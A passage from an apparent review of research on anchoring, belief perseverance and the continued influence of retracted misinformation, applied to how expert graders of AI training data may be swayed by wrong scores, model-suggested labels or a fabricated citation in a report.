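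According to a rival account, selective accessibility, people first consider whether the anchor could be right. A grader who wonders whether a report deserves a 5 looks for reasons it might, and notices a missing dose and a vague paragraph. Those flaws then come to mind easily when she chooses her grade. If this account is right, her written comments should become harsher along with her score. Withdrawing the 5 may not help much, because the flaws are real and she found them herself.

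Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested this account on legal professionals. Participants threw dice to determine a prosecutor's sentencing demand, then sorted words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. They sorted the incriminating words much faster after a high demand than after a low one, which suggests that the number had made them think of reasons for a long sentence. In 2019, however, Harris and colleagues failed to replicate one of the account's key findings.

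Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that an anchor changes how people use a scale without changing their view of the object. In their experiments, described in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015), people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight. Their estimates of the giraffe's height and of how many grand pianos would balance it did not change. They seemed to picture the same giraffe but to express its weight in fewer pounds. A grader affected in this way would give a report a lower score because an 8 now seemed like a very high grade, even though her opinion of the report and her comments on it would stay the same.

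These accounts have different implications for training data. If anchors only distort how a grader uses a scale, her choices between two reports should be largely unaffected, since they don't require a number. If anchors change which flaws she notices, they could bias her choices and comments too. A grading project could test this by collecting scores, comments and choices on the same reports. More than one account may be right. Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*, quotes Mussweiler and colleagues' suspicion that anchoring is several different phenomena with similar results.

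### Judges, prosecutors and dice

The evidence that anchoring affects experts comes largely from courts. In one of the four studies by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, German judges and prosecutors considered a criminal case in which a journalist telephoned to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given number of years. Bennett reports that participants asked about one year imposed an average of 25.43 months, and those asked about three years imposed 33.38 months. The weight of the anchor, which is the difference between the average sentences divided by the difference between the anchors, is 0.33.

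A journalist might have had a reason for choosing the number, so the researchers also tested numbers that meant nothing. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, which the instructions described as random. They then sentenced a woman for her twelfth theft from a supermarket. Those who had read the higher demand gave longer sentences. In case some participants had not believed the instructions, junior lawyers in a further study threw the dice themselves and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to give 3 or 9. Sentences were again longer after the higher number, although 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision.

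In a popular retelling that Quotewise reproduces, Kahneman says the average sentence was eight months after a dice roll of 9 and five months after a roll of 3. That is a three-month difference for a six-point difference in the roll, so the weight is 0.5. Kahneman describes the participants as experienced judges, but Englich, who ran the study, identifies them as junior lawyers. In the related studies, experienced judges were as biased as novices and felt more certain, and their certainty did not correlate with how biased they were.

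Rachlinski and colleagues point out that throwing dice before sentencing someone is strange, and that participants might not have taken the study seriously. Outside the law, a few experiments that used visibly random numbers, from a die or a spreadsheet, found no anchoring. The legal evidence is stronger for more ordinary anchors, such as a lawyer's demand. Palo Alto University summarises an analysis of many legal decisions in which anchoring persisted even when the demand was very high, though the effect was somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones.

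Several experiments by Rachlinski and colleagues included a group that saw no number, so we can directly calculate how much weight judges gave the number. In one, 167 federal magistrate judges set damages for a man who could no longer walk after a delivery truck hit him. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all of them rejected the motion, but they then awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had never seen it. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe another experiment, in which German judges received a sentencing demand from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor.

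| Who decided | What they saw first | Answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| German judges and prosecutors | A journalist's question about 12 or 36 months | 25.4 or 33.4 months | 0.33 |
| German judges | A student's demand for 12 or 34 months | Almost 8 months apart | About 0.36 |
| German junior lawyers | Dice showing 3 or 9 | 5 or 8 months | 0.50 |
| US magistrate judges | No figure, or $75,000 | $1,249,000 or $882,000 | 0.31 |
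| US administrative law judges | No figure, or a $415,300 award on a television show | Medians of $6,250 or $50,000 | 0.11 |
| US bankruptcy judges | No figure, or an old loan rate of 21% | 6.33% or 7.13% | 0.05 |

An anchor with a low weight can still have a large effect. The television award has a weight of only 0.11 because it was so far from what judges would otherwise have given, but it made their median award eight times larger. An invented figure that is wildly wrong could similarly distort an expert's judgment a lot, even if the expert mostly disregards it.

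Anchors can also pass from one expert to another. In a study that Englich describes, defence lawyers asked for longer sentences when the prosecutor had demanded 34 months than when the prosecutor had demanded 12. None said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. Judges and other prosecutors then saw both demands and decided the sentence. The prosecutor's number appeared to affect them mainly through the defence lawyer's reply. One evaluator's score could influence a second evaluator in the same way.

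### A wrong score from a colleague or a machine

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, tested experts on grading itself. They showed each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, the student had got four of the five parts right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had got one part right and deserved a 2. The teachers had a list of which parts were right, so they only had to count them. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a human colleague or to an AI grading system, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

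In the harsh version, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade when the 5 seemed to come from a colleague, and 1.58 points when it seemed to come from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The researchers' headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for differences among teachers and among their counties, and estimates the AI label's effect at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval, 0.10 to 0.50). In the lenient version, the average gaps were 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

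The confidence interval for the lenient result runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so the AI label could have had as large an effect there as in the harsh version. But Goulas and colleagues also analysed both versions together and found a statistically significant difference between them, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

Every teacher saw a 5, so the study measures the effect of the label, not of anchoring. Dividing the harsh gaps by three gives weights of 0.46 for a colleague's score and 0.53 for an AI's, but this assumes that teachers who saw no score would have given exactly 8. Some might have given 7 anyway. Many teachers probably dislike giving a student 2 out of 10 even when they have seen no other score, which could explain why the gaps were wider in the lenient version. Goulas and colleagues say that the teachers anchored strongly on the score. This is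 plausible, but they would have needed a group that saw no score to show it.

Goulas and colleagues also tried to find out why the label mattered. After grading, teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. The researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version to perceived ability, and conclude that teachers let the low score stand because they thought the AI was competent. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Because the ratings came after the grades, teachers may also have been justifying the grades they had just given.

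The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among their counterparts. Some confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that such teachers are more susceptible, but it gives no reason to think being good with technology protects a grader.

Fabricated support usually leads to lenient errors because it makes an output look better than it is. The study therefore gives little reason to think that an AI label would make the physician more generous to report A, but it is more relevant to report B. If an automated reviewer wrongly marked that report down for omitting the interaction, she might accept the low score more readily than she would a colleague's. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, though, wrong advice misled physicians about equally under either label.

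### When a model influences its own answer key

An anchor can be a label as well as a number. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotations from New Yorkers about COVID-19 and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some crowdworkers worked unaided, while others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested.

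When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, their majority choice matched 40% of the labels it had suggested. Among annotators who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The increase occurred even when annotators were told that the suggestions came from an AI. Those who saw suggestions spent no less time on each quotation and failed attention checks no more often than the others, so rushing does not explain the increase. They also felt more confident in their answers.

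Majority voting probably magnified the effect. If each of five annotators independently accepts a suggested label 45% of the time, a majority accepts it 41% of the time. If the suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority accepts it 84% of the time. Real annotators and labels vary more than this, but the calculation shows how a moderate influence on individuals can have a large effect on the final data.

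Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as an answer key to score GPT-4 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels and penalises adding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided key and 0.79 against the key from people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were identical both times. An open model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about vaccination. Majorities found four quotations in which people based their decision on data when working unaided, and 19 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

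The experiment shows that GPT-4's suggestions influenced the annotators, but not that they made the labels worse. The task was subjective, unaided annotators often disagreed, and GPT-4 may have noticed things they missed. Even so, GPT-4's higher score is misleading, because its suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against. Crowdworkers without special knowledge may follow suggestions more readily than physicians or engineers would, and Schroeder and colleagues call for the same test with experts.

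### Reviewers who revised their own scores

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) found no significant anchoring. It is the most direct test of whether experts stay too close to a score after learning that it was wrong. The team recruited 108 computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, to review a paper written for the study. Half saw an animated graph of the paper's main result, an improvement of 0.4 on a five-point scale. The others saw only the first frame, which showed an improvement of 0.02. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise their reviews. Blaming a fault gave reviewers no reason to penalise the paper's authors for the weak first version.

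| Score | Frozen graph, first score | Frozen graph, revised score | Animated graph throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation, out of 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The evaluation score, which rated how well the paper's evidence supported its conclusions, recovered completely. The overall score recovered about three-quarters of the way, leaving a weight of 0.25. That is not far below the weights for judges, but Liu and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. They had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.25 points, and the graph initially changed the overall score by only 0.52 points. Even a weight of one third would have left a difference of 0.17 points, smaller than the study was designed to detect. The scores also varied more than the team had expected.

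Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that a random reviewer who saw the animation gave a higher score than a random reviewer who had first seen the frozen graph, where 50% means no difference. For the overall scores, the chance was 59% at first and 50% after revision, with a confidence interval from 40% to 61% for the revised scores. The overall scores are therefore compatible with either no anchoring or complete anchoring. For the evaluation scores, the chance fell from 64% to 49%, with an interval from 38% to 59%, which is reasonable evidence against complete anchoring on the aspect of the paper that the correction most affected.

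More than half of the reviewers who got the corrected graph changed none of their scores. The comparison group shows that many reviewers gave the better graph little weight even when they saw it from the start, so unchanged scores don't necessarily mean that reviewers were being stubborn.

Reviewers who felt unsure of their judgment ended about half a point below their counterparts in the other group, while confident reviewers showed no difference. Each group had only 13 unsure reviewers, so the gap may be due to chance. The experiment also removed the social pressure of real reviewing, where a reviewer who changes her score may have to admit her mistake to colleagues.

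### Numbers the expert knows she should ignore

Liu and colleagues' reviewers knew that their first scores rested on a faulty graph, whereas nobody told the Greek teachers that the 5 was wrong, though they could have worked it out. An anchor might therefore lose its influence once people know it is out of date, but the studies of judges give some reason to doubt this.

Bennett describes an experiment in which 113 bankruptcy judges set a new interest rate for a truck driver's loan. All of them read that the original rate was irrelevant under a recent Supreme Court ruling. Those who also read that it had been 21% set an average rate of 7.13%, compared with 6.33% among the others. The difference was almost 1.5 points when judges who chose the prime rate, the standard rate the law told them to start from, were excluded. Rachlinski and colleagues describe another experiment in which judges learned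 what a plaintiff had demanded in settlement talks and were reminded that they could not use it at trial. A demand for $175,000 lowered their awards, and a demand for $10 million raised them.

Legally irrelevant information can still be true, however. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that a 21% rate may have suggested an unusually risky borrower, and that a settlement demand does reveal something about a case, so the judges might have been using real information that they were legally required to ignore. A trial result invented by an AI system may contain no information at all. The dice are a better comparison in that respect, and they still appeared to influence sentences. Warnings don't reliably prevent anchoring. Englich cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1996) in which telling people about anchoring beforehand did not reduce it.

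The timing of a correction may also matter. The bankruptcy judges learned the old rate and its irrelevance together, so they never had a chance to rely on it. Liu and colleagues' reviewers scored the paper and justified their scores before they learned of the fault. If anchoring works by bringing supporting reasons to mind, a late correction should be less effective, because the grader has had time to find those reasons and write them down. If it works by distorting the scale, the delay should matter much less.

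None of these experiments compared the effect of the same anchor when people believed it and after they had learned it was wrong. Researchers could test this for AI outputs by randomly assigning experts to four groups that all grade the same report. One group would see no score, and the other three would see the same wrong score. Of those three, one would believe the score, one would learn it was wrong as soon as they saw it, and one would learn this only after writing their comments. The group without a score would provide the unanchored grade that Goulas and colleagues lacked, and comparing the last two groups would show whether a late correction works less well than an immediate one.

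## Belief perseverance after the evidence is withdrawn

The physician may accept a colleague's correction that the trial in report A does not exist and still think that the two drugs interact. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, in which a person keeps a conclusion after the evidence that produced it has been completely discredited. Unlike anchoring, it does not require a number or suggested answer, only that the person came to hold a belief.

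Belief perseverance also differs from the continued influence effect, in which people go on using the discredited item itself. The physician shows continued influence if she later marks report B down and mentions the trial's figure for serious bleeding. Her belief has persevered if she never thinks of the trial again but marks report B down because she feels sure that such drugs interact. An auditor who searched her comments for the invented citation would catch only the first mistake.

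### Success and failure at random

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports the classic demonstration, two experiments on 144 female undergraduates and 60 high-school girls. Participants tried to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The researchers told them that they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers, and later explained that this feedback was false and had been assigned at random. Participants understood and accepted the explanation. Yet those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly.

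People kept believing bad results as well as flattering ones, so pride alone doesn't explain why the beliefs persisted. Observers who watched the test and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions. They are the better comparison for graders, because a physician who grades report A is also judging someone else's work.

Some participants received a longer debriefing that also described perseverance, and this generally eliminated their mistaken views of themselves. A standard debriefing withdraws the score but gives a person no reason to doubt anything else she has thought since. If a bad score reminded her of times when she misread her friends, those memories are real and stay with her after the score is withdrawn. The longer debriefing warns her that she probably looked for such memories because of the score, so they are a one-sided sample. However, it also reveals which answers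 the researchers would consider a mistake, so some participants may have changed their ratings without changing their minds.

*What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) describes several later attempts to improve the standard debriefing. In one, McFarland and colleagues (2007) explained to participants how the false feedback worked. Such revisions tend to remove more of the feedback's effect than the standard debriefing does, but researchers have not widely adopted them.

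### Two firefighters

A belief about one's own talents is very different from a belief about drugs. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, instead induced a belief about the world. They gave Stanford undergraduates booklets with short case studies of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including each firefighter's answers to five dilemmas with a risky and a cautious option. The successful firefighter took more risks than the unsuccessful one in half of the booklets and fewer in the other half.

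The first experiment had 70 participants. Everyone who read the cases wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two-thirds of these students then learned that the researchers had invented key information in the cases, had chosen at random which relationship each student would see, and did not know the true one. All the students then gave their own opinions anonymously. On one measure, they estimated how often superior and inferior firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The score was the estimate for superior firefighters minus the estimate for inferior ones. It could range from −100 to 100, and a positive score meant that the student thought superior firefighters would take more risks.

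A second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. This time the debriefing described the cases as entirely fictitious.

| What students did | Score after reading that risk-takers succeed | Score after reading that cautious firefighters succeed | Gap | Gap as a share of the gap without debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: explained, no debriefing | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 | |
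| First experiment: explained, then debriefed | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 | 71% |
| Second experiment: no explanation, no debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 | |
| Second experiment: explained, then debriefed | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 | 84% |
| Second experiment: no explanation, debriefed | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 | 45% |

Students who had seen neither version averaged 19.4, so the cases had shifted views in both directions, and the debriefing did not fully reverse either shift. In the first experiment, the debriefing reduced the effect so little that the reduction could be due to chance. In the second, 45% of the gap remained among students who had not written an explanation, and 84% among those who had. Writing an explanation had a significant effect when Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures. On one of them, a direct estimate of how many risks successful and failed firefighters take, the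 effect was in the same direction but not significant.

In interviews after the debriefing, the students could describe it accurately, and none suspected another trick. They still thought that the relationship they had read about was the true one. One student who had read about successful risk-takers warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite, but a single pair of made-up cases had convinced other participants of it.

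### Reasons that do not depend on the evidence

Anderson and colleagues argue that these results occur because people who explain a finding create reasons that can hold without it. Students in one group often described a brave firefighter who saves people from a burning building while a timid colleague looks on. Students in the other group described a careful firefighter who weighs the danger while a reckless colleague rushes in. Neither story depends on the two case studies, so each remains as convincing after the cases are withdrawn. The physician might similarly explain the invented trial by recalling that both drugs slow clotting, which is still true after she learns that the trial was fake.

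The students' written explanations give this account some support. In the first experiment, students who offered a general cause persevered more than those who only restated that the better firefighter in the booklet took more risks. In the second experiment, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Students also chose what to write, so the link may arise because those who already found the relationship plausible thought of causes more easily.

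The random assignment in the second experiment avoids that problem, but no group wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing. The experiment therefore can't show whether explaining made the belief harder to remove or made it stronger to begin with. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explaining a merely possible event in someone's life made that event seem more likely, so the second possibility is plausible. Either way, the student ends up with too strong a belief, but only the first possibility would mean that corrections work less well on people who have written an explanation.

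Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) offered a different account. They told some participants before the test that their feedback would be false. These participants had no reason to explain a result they knew was meaningless, yet their later self-ratings still followed it, much as they did for people who learned the truth afterwards. Wegner and colleagues suggested that people absorb a statement more readily than the denial that comes with it. If so, a belief can persist without an explanation to support it, and warning the physician in advance might not help much.

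As with anchoring, the timing of a correction could help separate these accounts, since an early correction should work better only if explanations sustain the belief. Perseverance probably does not require explanation, since the students who wrote nothing kept almost half of the effect, although they may have explained the cases to themselves. Gonçalves and colleagues found that some of the effect remained even when the evidence was the colour of balls drawn from a box, which gives people little to explain.

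Some perseverance may also be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that even bogus data can remind people of real evidence they had overlooked. If the fake trial reminds the physician of a genuine fact about clotting, she may sensibly stay above her original 0.5. But the students who read opposite cases moved in opposite directions, and they could not all have moved toward the truth. Had the fake trial found no interaction, the physician would have looked for reassuring facts instead. She should therefore give the facts she found less weight than if she had searched for facts both for and against an interaction.

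### Newer tests of how much survives

The firefighter experiments had only 10 or 20 people in each group, but the result has held up in a larger sample. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, tested 366 people, most of them recruited online in the UK. They added a summary of an invented research study to the invented cases, making their version more like a fabricated trial. Participants rated the relationship on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that risk-taking makes no difference. The average rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after they read the material. It fell only to 5.10 after they learned that the study had never taken place, so about 65% of the shift remained.

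Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, tested opinions about remote work, a subject on which people had views, whereas most people have no settled opinion about firefighters and risk. They showed 876 young adults in the UK a made-up article about an international study that supposedly found that companies with remote workers are more productive. The average opinion rose from 4.08 to 4.82, then fell to 4.62 after the retraction. The article had less influence than the firefighter material, but about 73% of its influence remained.

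Siebert and Siebert counted 42% of participants as persevering in the remote-work study, compared with 68.5% in the firefighter study. They suggest that people with existing opinions are harder to sway. That is plausible, but they also used a stricter threshold for remote work, which would have lowered the figure by itself. To count as persevering, a participant had to remain at least 0.5 points from her original opinion in the remote-work study, compared with 0.2 points in the firefighter study.

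If the physician's belief behaved like these opinions, it would fall from 0.80 to about 0.70 after the fabrication is exposed, instead of returning to 0.50. This is a rough estimate because an opinion scale is not a probability scale. Both studies measured opinions within about 20 minutes, whereas a physician may learn of a fabrication weeks after she graded the report.

Neither study reproduced the success of the longer 1975 debriefing. Siebert and Siebert gave some of the people who had persevered a short text that explained the bias, illustrated it and warned against it. In the firefighter study, they ended up 0.76 points above their original opinion, compared with 1.19 points for those who filled in an unrelated questionnaire. In the remote-work study, the figures were 0.84 and 1.41. The text therefore removed between a third and two-fifths of the remaining bias. A text on a screen may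 be less persuasive than the explicit discussion that Ross and colleagues' participants received.

Arguments for the opposite view worked better than a warning, as one would expect if people keep the belief because they still have reasons for it after the evidence is withdrawn. But this is only weak evidence for that explanation, because good arguments would change people's opinions even if they had never read a fabrication.

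### When debriefing works

Other researchers have found that debriefing removes most false beliefs. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), 52% of participants came to believe in a childhood event that had never happened to them. Only 6.8% still believed in it immediately after the debriefing, and 8% three days later. *Debriefing works* (2023) reports a similar result for fake news stories. A week after a detailed debriefing, belief in the stories had fallen, and participants found them less believable than stories they were seeing for the first time. Some participants still had a memory of the events, but most of these participants knew it was false.

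These results are compatible with the firefighter experiments because the debriefings gave people different information. Someone who learns that a childhood event never happened has the answer. The firefighter debriefing withdrew the evidence but left the question open, since the researchers said they did not know the true relationship. Similarly, the physician's colleague can tell her that the trial does not exist, but the drugs might still interact. She would probably recover better if he could also show her good evidence that they don't.

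The specificity of the correction also matters. Greenspan and Loftus showed 373 students a video of a theft and asked some of them leading questions, such as one implying that the thief took a camera when he had taken a wallet. A week after a typical debriefing, some students still gave the wrong details. In a second study, with 439 participants, the effect disappeared when the debriefing named and described the false information. Remembering a video is different from judging a medical claim, but the result suggests that a general notice about invented citations in a batch of reports would help the physician less than one that identified the trial and its supposed finding.

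### People with expertise

Almost all of these participants were students or members of the public, but Nissani and Hoefler-Nissani (1992) tested 19 natural scientists with doctorates who worked at two major universities. An instruction manual led the scientists to use a false formula that made spheres seem 50% larger than they are. They then measured the volume of real spheres by filling them with water, and the measurements contradicted the formula. All but one clung to the formula, even after repeating the comparison with a larger sphere.

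The experiment shows that scientific training does not guarantee that people will abandon a recently acquired belief. It did not test withdrawn evidence, however, because nobody told the scientists that the manual was wrong. They had to choose between a printed formula and their own measurements, and a careful scientist might reasonably suspect her measurements first.

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the firefighter experiment with experts in their own field. Expertise could help, because a physician who knows a lot about two drugs should change her view less after reading about one more trial, but it could also hurt, because she can think of a plausible mechanism for almost any result. The remote-work study tentatively suggests that existing opinions reduce how much people's beliefs change at first, but not the share of that change that remains after the evidence is withdrawn.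 However, its participants had opinions about offices rather than professional knowledge.

### Graders who must write down their reasons

Grading projects often ask experts to write explanations, as the firefighter students did. HelpSteer3's annotators gave a written reason for every preference, and the experts in GDPval justified their rankings in writing. If explaining a finding makes people keep believing it, writing these explanations could prolong the effect of a fabrication.

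The firefighter results, especially those of the first experiment, suggest that comments explaining a cause are riskier than comments restating the evidence. Suppose the physician writes that report A cites a randomised trial of the interaction. That comment no longer supports the report once she learns that the trial is fake. But if she writes that the report is right to warn patients because both drugs slow clotting, that explanation will still seem true afterwards.

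Grading also adds a pressure that Anderson and colleagues tried to keep out of their experiments, which is the pressure to stay consistent with an earlier statement. The students in those experiments gave their final opinions anonymously, and had earlier described two cases only because the instructions required it. A physician's comment is her professional opinion and her employer has a copy, so she has to contradict it if she changes her mind.

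But someone who expects to justify a grade may also read more carefully and spot the fabrication before it does harm. Tetlock (1983) found some evidence for this when he asked people to judge a criminal case. Most gave too much weight to whatever evidence came first, but those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their opinion did not. Finding out only after reading did not prevent the mistake. Graders normally know from the start that they must give reasons, which is the condition that helped. But Tetlock withdrew none of the evidence, so his experiment does not show that accountability helps people abandon a belief they have already formed.

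Written justifications could therefore reduce the damage from fabrications that are never exposed but increase the damage that remains after exposure. Suppose that 60 of 100 physicians accept an invented trial when they only have to give a score, and 40 accept it when they must also explain the score. If a correction leaves 45% of the effect in physicians who gave only a score and 84% in those who explained it, as in the firefighter experiment, the total remaining effect is equivalent to 27 fully persuaded physicians without justifications and about 34 with them. The acceptance figures are invented, but they show that justifications can be worth having even if they make perseverance worse, particularly when most fabrications go undetected.

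Liu and colleagues' experiment with peer reviewers had a more encouraging result. The reviewers had also justified their scores before learning about the faulty graph, but they received a working graph in its place, and their average score for the paper's evidence recovered completely. The physician gets nothing to replace the trial, so her situation is more like that of the firefighter students.

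### Justifying a choice nobody made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives a reason to doubt that comments help an auditor see why an expert gave a grade. Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. After four of those choices, the page that asked for a justification secretly showed the response the person had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected.

Annotators pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 trials, so 91% of swaps went undetected (95% confidence interval, 86.2% to 94.2%). One annotator had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed a competing answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

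Most justifications were not like that one, however:

| What the annotator wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Wrote something too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Annotators clearly defended the rejected response in about a fifth of the trials. More often they described the response they had actually chosen, which suggests they remembered something of it. The undetected justifications were as long as ordinary ones and took as long to write, so an auditor could not have identified them by length or writing time. A fluent comment is therefore poor evidence that the annotator had those reasons when choosing.

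The 91% figure probably exaggerates how little annotators knew about their own choices. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a later questionnaire, and may have taken it for a technical fault. Many annotators may also have had no real preference to remember. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A physician who has spent an hour on two drug-safety reports would be much harder to fool about which one she preferred.

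Wu did not test perseverance. The annotators were not experts, no AI had fabricated evidence for them, and nobody corrected a false belief. Every swapped trial required a justification, so the study cannot show whether writing one made people more or less likely to notice the swap. Wu also did not ask anyone to compare the same pair again, which would have shown whether defending a rejected response made people like it more. Earlier experiments that Wu cites did find such changes in matters of taste and political opinion. Swapped choices between faces influenced people's later choices, and people who unknowingly defended reversed answers to a political survey changed how they intended to vote. It remains untested whether a physician would come to believe a medical claim in the same way.

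## Continued influence of a corrected fabrication

The fabricated trial may also continue to influence the physician when she regrades report A. She knows the trial does not exist, but she might approve the report's urgent warning to patients because she still has in mind the 40% rise in serious bleeding that the trial supposedly found. Much of the research on this continued influence effect uses a story about a burning warehouse.

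### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 undergraduates 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. One message attributed the fire to a short circuit in a closet. In most versions, the next message said the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Some students read in the eleventh message that the closet had actually been empty.

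After a ten-minute distraction task, the students answered ten questions that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers counted answers that drew on paint, gas or careless storage. Students who had read the correction averaged 3.40 such answers, and students who had read the same story without it averaged 3.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet 80% of those who had read the correction could recall it.

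When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas. The students used the false information mostly to explain details such as the fumes.

As a baseline, a third group of students read from the start that the closet was empty. In their account, paint and gas cylinders appeared only as goods on sale in a shop across the street.

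| What students read about the closet | Answers drawing on paint, gas or carelessness |
|---|---|
| It was empty | 1.13 |
| It held paint and gas | 3.88 |
| It held paint and gas, then a correction | 3.40 |

The baseline is above zero because the researchers counted any mention of carelessness, which anyone might suspect after a fire. The false fact raised the count by 2.75, from 1.13 to 3.88. The correction lowered it by only 0.48, leaving it 2.27 above the baseline, or 83% of the original effect.

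Comparing corrected students with uncorrected ones shows how much influence the correction removed. Measuring how much remained requires comparing the corrected students with the group that never read the false fact, which shows how students answer without it. A grading project needs the same baseline, because a correction could greatly lower the grade a physician gives and still leave it well above the grade she would have given without the fabrication.

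### Why people go on using a corrected fact

Johnson and Seifert thought that the correction left people without an explanation for the smoke, explosions and fumes, which they had attributed to the paint and gas before learning that the closet had been empty. People may return to a discredited cause because they have no other.

They tested this in a second experiment with 81 students by giving some of them a replacement cause for the fire. These students read that the closet was empty, then that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which suggested arson. They averaged 2.60 inferences based on paint and gas, compared with 4.14 for students who read only that the closet was empty and 4.32 for students who read no correction. Students who read about the arson but never about the paint averaged 2.10. The correction therefore had almost no effect on its own, but adding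 a replacement cause removed most of the original story's influence.

However, students given the replacement cause still mentioned the paint or gas directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 times for students who had never read about either. Some of these mentions came from a test that asked students to recall the messages, so they are weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than the inferences are.

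Another account is that the effect is a failure of memory, in which the false fact comes to mind when someone needs an explanation but the correction does not. A student could recall the correction when asked about it and still not think of it when asked about the explosions. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, also found that the effect occurs in people who remember the retraction well.

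*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) reports a result that fits the memory account better. In two of its online experiments using the warehouse story (157 and 166 people), one group read only the correction, which said that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas had been empty. These people had no earlier explanation to give up, yet they referred to paint and gas about as often as people who had also read the original claim that the closet contained them.

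This is evidence against the idea that people hold on to an explanation they have already built. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a gap is responsible, because people still needed a cause for the explosions and the correction mentioned a possible one. Either way, a project that tells all its graders about an invented trial might introduce the trial's claim to graders who never saw it.

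In further experiments with the story, reported in 1994, Johnson and Seifert compared immediate and later corrections. Students who received the correction immediately made as many inferences from the false fact as students who received it later. If corrections fail because people struggle to find and undo every conclusion they have already drawn, the immediate correction should have worked better. But the delay was only a few messages long.

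The effect could also arise because readers doubt the correction. A statement that the closet was empty does not explain why anyone reported paint there, so a reader may not know which message to trust. The doubt is reasonable in this story because oily smoke and explosions fit paint and gas cylinders better than they fit envelopes. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect sensible inference from the rest of the story.

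If doubt were the main cause, explaining how the false claim arose should help. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested this on 365 people. Some read a bare correction, and others also read that the original claim had been a lie or an honest mistake. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but the researchers found no evidence that either explanation worked better than the bare correction. A second experiment gave the same result, but the continued influence effect was much weaker in a new story about a van crash, which suggests that the warehouse story produces an unusually strong effect.

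Explaining to the physician that the AI system hallucinated the trial would therefore probably add little to telling her that it does not exist.

### How much influence usually remains

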